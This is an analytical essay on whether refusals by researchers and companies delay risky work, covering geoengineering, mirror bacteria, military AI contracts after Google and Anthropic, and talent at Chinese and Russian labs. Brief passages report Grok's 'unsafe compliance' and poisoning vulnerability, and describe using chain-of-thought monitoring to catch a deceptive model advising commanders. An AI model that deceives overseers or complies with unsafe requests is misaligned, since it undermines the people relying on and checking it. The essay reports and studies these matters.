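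Make Sunsets told the EPA that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet, put several million tons of particles into the air, tens of millions of times that mass. Make Sunsets may be doing poor science, but its releases are too small to affect the climate. It was still launching balloons in February 2026. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that by December the company had enough money for only another 13 months.

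Stardust is a much more serious operation. It had received $75 million of the $115.8 million that Hiar traced to nine companies with sunlight-limiting technology. *The strange and totally real plot to blot out the sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) describes it as a "highly credentialed" group of 25 people. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, is a nuclear physicist and a former deputy chief scientist of Israel's atomic energy commission. Stardust told investors in 2023 that it had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. SCoPEx, which had a committee and published its plans, never tested particles outdoors.

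The company kept the composition of its particles secret until May 2026 and required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying the technology. It then revealed that the particles were made of a form of silica and posted six papers, most of them with co-authors from leading universities (Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*), so not all mainstream researchers had stayed away.

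Some of Stardust's critics have been working on the same problems for years. David Keith, who helped start SCoPEx, and Daniele Visioni of Cornell University dismissed as "nonsense" Stardust's claim that its particles would be chemically inert in the stratosphere. They said any solid surface would affect the chemistry there and might speed up damage to the ozone layer. Both wanted governments to fund the research openly, fearing that a company would exaggerate the safety of its product and lobby for its use. Marianna Linz, an expert on the stratosphere, found that Stardust's safety proposals contained a basic misconception about water vapour, and said the company was violating its own principles on transparency (SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*).

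After the papers appeared, a scientist at ETH Zurich told SRM360 that many of the ideas were new and potentially promising. But the scientist thought Stardust was concentrating on chemical reactions at the particles' surface, which were not among the most serious drawbacks of sulphuric acid, the usual material. It was also unclear whether solid particles would be feasible or any safer. These criticisms concern a competent project's priorities and openness, and are very different from the criticisms of He Jiankui's experiment.

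In 2024 Stardust also asked Janos Pasztor, a former senior United Nations climate official, for paid advice on how to win public trust. The company endorsed his report, but by March 2025 it had not carried out all his recommendations, according to Undark (2025). Pasztor told SRM360 in 2026 that the endorsement would be meaningless unless Stardust acted on it. The company got better advice by bringing in a critic, but it could still decide how much of that advice to follow.

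Public funding also continues. The British government's research agency ARIA is funding five outdoor experiments on cooling the climate. In the only one that involves the stratosphere, scientists will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the air there and bring all of it back for analysis. ARIA requires researchers to publish their results even when a method proves unsafe or unworkable, whereas Stardust decides for itself what to disclose.

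Abstention seems to have done little to delay private development, and the lack of SCoPEx's measurements has probably delayed public knowledge of the risks. Stardust has lacked independent scrutiny more than skill. We can't tell how much of that lack of scrutiny comes from abstention, because a company seeking patents would have kept secrets anyway.

### Who could cool the whole planet?

Developing particles is much easier than using them to change the climate. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of 20 advanced nations could cool the Earth alone. Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith put the number at ten in a study summarised in the Salata Institute's *New paper* (2025), because cooling the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Only the United States and China could keep going against strong opposition from other countries.

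In the simple model with equally cautious groups, reducing the number of groups from 20 to two lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead from 97% to 29%. The real figures could be very different, because governments act in their own interests and the model assumes they don't. But the drop shows how much a project's cost and scale can matter. American and Chinese engineers might delay a project for years by refusing to build the aircraft, but refusing to release small balloons would achieve almost nothing.

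### The call to stop work on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, with all its main molecules reversed, would be far more dangerous. Immune systems and many of the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

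In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that funders should not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making mirror molecules for medicines. Several of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making mirror cells and then stopped. The group estimated that nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

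Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should stop. The boundary is hard to draw because some tools for producing mirror proteins could help both a drug company and someone trying to build a mirror cell. Some researchers thought the alarm was premature and worried that broad restrictions would hinder useful chemistry. By the end of 2025, nobody had announced making a mirror bacterium, and there was no binding international ban.

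It is too early to say whether the call caused any delay, since nobody expected a mirror bacterium so soon. But it had a big advantage over the other boycotts, because some of the people who renounced the work were among the few who had been trying to do it. In the example with ten groups, this is like persuading the bold groups to stop, which cuts the chance from 55% to 8% if both agree. There is no project to judge for quality, but a small group of amateurs would have great difficulty with work that the leading specialists can't yet do, partly because so much of the skill is tacit.

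### Skill, cost and people who can say no

| | Who has the skill | Cost | What funders and regulators did | Did abstention delay the work? | Did it lower the quality? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germline editing | Many specialists in gene editing and fertility | Within reach of a small company | China and the US blocked it; investors backed new companies in 2025 | Yes, with the help of the law | Perhaps in 2018, but less so in 2025 |
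| Small balloon releases | Almost anyone | Low | The EPA asked questions; customers paid | Hardly | Probably, but with little effect on the climate |
| Development of particles for geoengineering | Small teams of experts | Tens of millions of dollars | Investors funded Stardust; Britain funded open research | Little sign of it | Less scrutiny, though the staff are skilled |
| Mirror bacteria | A few leading laboratories, none able to do it yet | Probably high | Scientists asked funders to refuse | Too early to tell | No project to judge |

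The number of people with the necessary skill matters most when the work costs little money. Sending up a balloon takes so little expertise that scientists cannot prevent it by refusing to help. Embryo editing requires more, but thousands of people have at least part of the relevant training, and He Jiankui needed only a small team. A boycott of mirror life is more likely to work because the lack of a single specialist might stall a project. That could change if AI systems can supply the specialist's knowledge.

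Regulators can affect groups that ignore their colleagues' opinions. He Jiankui disregarded other scientists' advice but had to serve a prison sentence. Make Sunsets, however, kept launching balloons after the EPA demanded information. A ban can also stop the wrong people, such as university researchers experimenting openly, while a company continues in secret. Jinnah and colleagues, several of whom had served on the SCoPEx committee, called for standard rules for outdoor experiments to reduce such conflicts.

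Funders have a similar power until someone else offers to pay. After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 and made its grants conditional on following them. University scientists depended on that money, so ignoring the guidelines could have ended their research. Private companies could ignore them, though many complied. Stardust and the embryo-editing companies don't need public grants, so a government has little influence over them if it only withdraws its own funding. Private money has been less of a problem with mirror life so far, perhaps because investors see little profit in an organism that may be decades away.

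## Who replaces the people and companies that refuse military AI work?

When a company refuses to build AI for the American military, the Pentagon can usually pay another company to do it. Google gave up its part in Project Maven in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. Within seven months the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Neither refusal stopped the work, but the Pentagon may have lost some capability for a while, and the replacements may be less careful.

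### Project Maven after Google

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and Google was an early partner. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and has been the main contractor since. Gregory Allen, one of the guide's two authors, argued in 2018 that AI researchers should help with some military work.

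The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. That month Vincent (2025) reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to give Maven stable long-term funding. By then the military was using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

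Besides finding people and vehicles in drone footage, Maven now puts data from satellites, radar and intelligence reports on one map, suggests which weapons could hit a target, and lets the user order the strike. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have managed without it.

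It is unclear whether Google's departure delayed any of this. If it did, the Pentagon has long since made up for the delay.

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates. A faster system makes more mistakes unless it also becomes more accurate. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong target, 100 strikes would produce two mistakes and 1,000 would produce 20. To keep the number at two for 1,000 strikes, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2%.

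### The reported breach at Clarifai

When Google left, some people worried that the Pentagon would have to rely on smaller and less secure companies. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) raised this concern after Wired reported that someone in Russia had hacked Clarifai, a start-up with its own Maven contract. According to an incident report seen by Wired, the attack could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data. Two people told the magazine that Clarifai waited at least several weeks to tell the Pentagon.

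The story came partly from a lawsuit by Amy Liu, an Air Force captain who had worked at Clarifai. She said the company fired her when she asked it to report the hack, according to SC Magazine's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project*. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, disputed much of this in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that an automated program had got into one isolated research server but hadn't reached any data, algorithms or code, and that Clarifai had told the Pentagon after an outside firm investigated.

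Google's withdrawal cannot have caused the breach, because Clarifai found it in November 2017, about six months before Google decided to leave. Even if Wired's account is right, it shows only that one of the remaining contractors had a security problem. Palantir, which took over most of the work, was much larger and already specialised in handling government data.

Zeiler also said that two employees had asked to leave the Maven work and that Clarifai had moved them to other projects. In the 2020 survey of AI professionals, a fifth of respondents said they would avoid a military contract this way.

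### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

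Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He worried about accidental harm from lethal autonomous warfare, because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be very serious. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because of deliberate harm, since AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

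In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

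Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case involved both self-selection and exclusion, because Anthropic's refusal was followed by a government ban from all military work, including work the company wanted to continue.

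Supporters of the Pentagon think elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system controls how they may use it. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier if it wanted different terms. Switching would have removed the uncertainty without a designation.

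Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and was discussing using a newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

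On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the May hearing, the two judges later in the majority had worried about how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), a worry that also applies to the models that replace Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

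### Did the Pentagon lose capability?

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced a deal on the day of the deadline, and Google signed in April. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) compared the terms of several contracts with the help of legal experts.

| Company | Accepted use for any lawful purpose? | Limits on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons |
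| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No | The contract prohibited both |
| xAI | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI | Yes | The published part seemed to rule out some kinds of mass surveillance |
| Google | Yes | The contract says the AI "should not be used for" either without human oversight, but experts think this is unenforceable |

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought Google would also have to remove any technical safeguards that prevented the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI had published less of its contract, so its terms could be weaker than they look.

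In February few people thought the replacements were as good as Claude. Allen said in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) that he did not consider xAI's model, Grok, a peer of Claude's across everything the Pentagon needed. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that defence officials admitted replacing Claude would be very difficult. Claude had been the only model of its kind on the military's classified networks, and engineers needed a lot of time to connect another.

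On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no test results or survey figures. He had also negotiated with Amodei and written the memo that justified the designation, so he had an interest in saying the move had gone well. But his claim is plausible, since AI models improve quickly and he was talking about newer versions.

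An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the gap on the government's platform, which didn't let staff build AI agents or use AI in their inboxes. Claude had never been on that platform, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much capability the Pentagon lost when it removed Claude from classified systems.

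Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have caused the Pentagon about half a year of difficult engineering, and perhaps little lasting loss of capability. The military also had Claude for part of that time. News reports described the military using it through Maven during the war in Iran, after Anthropic had refused the new terms.

The next company to refuse will probably have less effect. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. He wanted it to have several so that it could keep up as the leading company changed. If one supplier objects to a contract, the military can then use another model already on its networks.

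### The warnings about Grok

The strongest evidence that a replacement might be less careful concerns Grok. The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 February that a team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, had warned its leaders about the model. The team wrote in its report that Grok showed a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when it ran without extra safeguards.

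The other warnings came from unnamed people, who told the Journal that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found security problems in Grok during a classified review in November 2024 that other models, including Claude, did not have. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, where bad data corrupts what an AI system relies on. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own model.

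Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down in mid-February. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety to more senior officials. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. He did not confirm this to the Journal, but referred its reporters to a post in which he praised his team and said it had faced "impossible situations".

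Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to work with xAI and would soon add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. A GSA official said his agency had evaluated Grok rigorously and was keeping to its plans. Neither official addressed the specific faults the Journal described.

Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated many of the warnings in a letter to Hegseth on 15 March. Her letter (Warren, 2026) cites the Journal on the NSA review and Johnson's departure, so it is not independent evidence of either. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing, and what would stop a faulty answer from contributing to a mistaken strike.

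In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both were cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. This partly addresses the worry about leaks. It doesn't show that Grok will refuse dangerous requests, because the clearance concerns data security.

The NSA's review is two years old, and xAI has released several versions of Grok since. None of these reports describes an accident with Grok in a military operation, but that is only slightly reassuring because the Pentagon would probably keep such an accident secret.

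If the replacements are as capable as Claude, even a small loss of reliability would increase the total harm from accidents. Suppose a quarter of the work went to a model that failed twice as often as Claude, and the rest went to models as reliable as Claude. The overall failure rate, and so the accidental harm, would rise by 25%, with no loss of capability to offset it. Nobody outside the government knows what share of the classified work Grok does.

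### The people who left Google

When news of Google's likely deal leaked in April 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about a thousand. At least four people have since left or announced they would, publicly citing the deal as a reason.

| | Role at Google | Departure in 2026 | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist working on AI safety | 9 June | The contract had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance |
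| René Mayrhofer | Director of Android platform security | Expected in August | Management had lost its "moral compass" |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist | October | Google had no meaningful oversight of military and classified uses |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer | 20 October | She did not want to help a company whose technology would help kill people |

Turner, Kirsch and Liguori worked at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Liguori joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google's contract with the Israeli government had already troubled her. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

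Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, and that staff have ways to raise concerns (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026)). In February 2025, it had dropped the promise in those principles not to build AI for weapons. Liguori told Bloomberg that managers had responded to staff by encouraging them to trust the company's leaders (International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

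Only one of the four worked on AI safety, though Mayrhofer worked on computer security. Four people are too few to show whether safety staff are more likely to leave. If safety researchers made up 5% of the company's staff, a random group of four leavers would include at least one of them about 19% of the time. The four are also only the people whose reasons became public. The BBC found others who had left or were preparing to leave, but didn't say how many.

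Some departures had other causes. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, left in August 2026, and no public evidence links his decision to the Pentagon deal. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes several prominent researchers leaving at the same time, amid wider problems at DeepMind. Counting all of them as protesters would greatly exaggerate how much talent Google lost because of the deal.

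In 2018 an engineer who disliked Maven could ask for a different project. Avoiding military work is harder with a general-purpose model, because the military uses much the same Gemini as everyone else. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that improvements meant for peaceful purposes might now help to harm people. When such a researcher resigns, Google loses as much skill for its civilian products as for its military work. The resignation may have little effect on the military, since the Pentagon can switch to ChatGPT or Grok.

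### Alex Turner's attempt to change the contract

Turner tried to influence Google from inside before he left. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he did not think a mass resignation would work. He believed Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive most AI projects. He hoped to persuade just one of those few people, Jeff Dean.

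Dean had promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he and other staff from Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had encouraged some of them to sign. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because it reminded them that Google had given up Maven and they feared it might back out again. Staff can therefore make their employer a less attractive supplier without leaving, and these staff had influence partly because they still worked there.

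Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts with governments. Under the proposal, a seven-person review body chosen by Google's chief scientist would have advised on military contracts. Google's cloud business would have had two seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but would have had to tell the AI staff in a yearly report.

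He discussed the problem with Dean over lunch in March. In April he sent the proposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who told him to show it to two senior policy staff. They passed him on to junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Turner learned that Google had signed the deal from a group chat late one night.

Google's leaders had promised worried staff never to agree to such terms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that "a seat at the table" does not work, because people with strong ethical commitments failed to get a single binding term into the contract. He wants laws, independent auditors and review bodies that companies cannot quietly abolish.

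Turner's account is detailed, but it covers one negotiation, and he could see only part of it. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have changed the contract, but Dean may have made one and lost. Turner also admits that the presence of concerned leaders may have prevented something worse, and that a Google ethics review apparently led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract. People inside may have more influence over an obvious weapons project than over a general agreement whose eventual uses nobody can list.

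### Refuse, leave or stay?

Staff protests changed Google's decision in 2018 but failed in 2026, partly because Google's competitors had already signed similar contracts, so refusing would have made it the exception. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists that had helped staff organise in 2018.

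The argument that somebody else will do the work is strong here. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. But he thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have formed a coalition if Google had shown its independence earlier. The Pentagon would have found three refusals much harder to work around than one, especially since it considered Grok weaker than Claude. The government might then have tried to compel the companies, as Hegseth had threatened to do to Anthropic.

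The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up its two prohibitions, so they would have disappeared even if the company had accepted the terms. By accepting, Anthropic could have kept its staff, who knew Claude's weaknesses, involved while the government went on using a model it trusted on classified networks. But the military could then have used Claude for purposes that Anthropic thought the model could not handle safely. The argument that a careful supplier should stay is much stronger when the supplier can keep its safeguards.

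Refusing also drew attention to the terms that other companies accepted. After its deal, OpenAI faced protests from employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI was easier to criticise for accepting weaker limits because it had publicly supported Anthropic's. A company that refuses may therefore influence its replacement's contract even if it cannot avoid being replaced.

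Concerned people who stay can make a company look more responsible than it is. Turner argues that if someone promises not to support autonomous weapons and then stays after their company signs a deal to do so, governments and employers learn not to take the next promise seriously. The physicists who refused to work on missile defence in the 1980s also worried about lending their reputations to a project. But someone who stays and publicly criticises the contract doesn't endorse it in the same way as someone who stays silent. That criticism is more useful when it comes from someone with more than 20 years' seniority or a famous name, whose departure would also hurt the company more.

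It may therefore make sense to stay while the company is still deciding and leave once it has decided. Turner did roughly this, and thinks he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and became an independent researcher, so his safety work continues outside Google.

### Who could still refuse an order or report an abuse?

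After a company signs a contract, its staff can also prevent harm by refusing an unlawful order or reporting it to an investigator. A project loses this protection when everyone willing to do either has left.

How much protection is lost when people refuse military AI work depends on where they worked. Anthropic could not directly see what the military did with Claude, so most of its engineers could not have reported an abuse on a classified network. Soldiers, military lawyers and contractors with security clearances are much more likely to see an unlawful strike or surveillance operation. Engineers at an AI company are better placed to refuse when the government asks them to weaken a model's safeguards, and Google has reportedly agreed to weaken its safeguards on request.

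Reporting a problem can be risky. Liu said she lost her job at Clarifai after urging the company to report a hack. Johnson's team sent its warnings about Grok to senior officials, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway. But the team's memos left a record that journalists and a senator could later ask about.

AI can replace some of the people who might refuse, even if nobody resigns. If 20 soldiers using AI can choose targets as well as 2,000 once did, far fewer people see each decision and could object to it. A fully autonomous weapon would have no operator who could refuse to fire at the moment of the attack. Similarly, a government that uses AI to read people's messages no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of analysts.

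Someone also has to monitor the AI itself. Developers can sometimes detect deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Turner fears that nobody with the right training will do this on classified networks, because Google's staff will not have access and the military may not have enough experts of its own. A deceptive model would then be harder to catch, and it might influence commanders. He hopes the military will develop this expertise with help from the government's AI testing centre, but to do so it would have to recruit some of the people who are now most reluctant to work for it.

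## Are state-backed AI laboratories short of talent, and are they less careful?

A state-backed laboratory is one that a government owns, funds or directs. The best-known laboratories in China, Russia and the Gulf range from government institutes to ordinary businesses with political obligations. Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, and the American military buys its most advanced AI from private companies.

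| Laboratory | Country | The state's part in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | Private company that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Private start-up with Alibaba among its investors |
| Z.ai | China | Listed company; Tsinghua University researchers founded it and city governments' funds have invested |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Part of a listed company |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Government research institute |
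| Sber | Russia | Bank in which the state owns just over half the shares |
| Yandex | Russia | Private; Russian investors bought it in 2024 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Belongs to Abu Dhabi's government |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's government founded and funds it |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | The country's sovereign wealth fund created it in 2025 |

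The Chinese government can demand help from private AI companies, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to help the intelligence services when asked. American officials also accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But the government does not necessarily choose these companies' staff or run their research, so we can learn little about a Chinese weapons laboratory from evidence about DeepSeek.

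### Where DeepSeek found its researchers

DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive ones. Some commentators credited a team of inexperienced young graduates. Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked this by tracing the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, but the 31 people in the core team were established scientists who averaged more than 1,500 citations each.

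In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, the same two researchers covered seven papers and 356 people. They could trace the affiliations of 271 people, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The same was true of 10 of the 31 core members. The 80 people who had studied or worked in the United States were the most cited group, and most of them now live in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of those also returned to China.

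The median DeepSeek researcher's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but partly because of DeepSeek's success, as other scientists quickly began citing its 2025 papers. The study also covers only people who joined, so it misses talented graduates who turned DeepSeek down for Google or a job outside AI. Even so, DeepSeek found enough skilled people to build a leading model, and it found most of them in China.

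It could do this partly because, like an attractive private employer, it lets its researchers publish their methods and become famous for them, which a classified laboratory could not allow.

China has also made it harder for AI staff to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That March, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Unlike screening, these limits keep people on a project who might otherwise leave. But they may also deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning, and they cut staff off from foreign colleagues who could pass on tacit knowledge.

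An engineer who worries about a project but cannot easily leave might stay and complain. But public protest is riskier in China than in California, so a Chinese laboratory could keep its conscientious staff without hearing their objections.

### Three months behind, or eight

Chinese models are close to the American leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each major open-weight model lagged by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. By December the best closed model had reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

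Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

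Open models appear further behind on tests whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

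Kimi K3.1 Pro's results vary in the same way. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis index placed the model behind only Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology site, reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for real tasks. Three months is therefore probably near the low end, and closed laboratories also have stronger models they have not released.

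### Talent or chips?

Even a gap of eight months is too small to suggest that China's leading laboratories lack skilled people. Chips seem to limit them more. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times in November, cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost access to chips in overseas data centres.

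More computing power can also improve a model within months, before a company has time to hire or train many more people. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same basic model as K3, with much more computing power used for its later training. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and was better at every kind of task Moonshot had trained it for.

Skill still matters, because a clever team can get more from the chips it has. A less inventive team can also copy a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models could use about 20 of the flaws to run any code they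 liked, but Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them, although on Raschka's measure of general ability it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly at difficult cyberattacks. If so, a laboratory's general scores may overstate what its staff could achieve on a new problem.

### Russia after the emigration of 2022

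Russia has lost far more people than China. Hundreds of thousands left after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and began calling up reservists that September. In December 2022 the minister for digital development, Maksut Shadaev, said about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, were abroad, although he thought 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. When Yandex split in 2024, its Dutch parent company kept several foreign businesses and more than a thousand staff. The parent company became Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and rents out computing power for AI.

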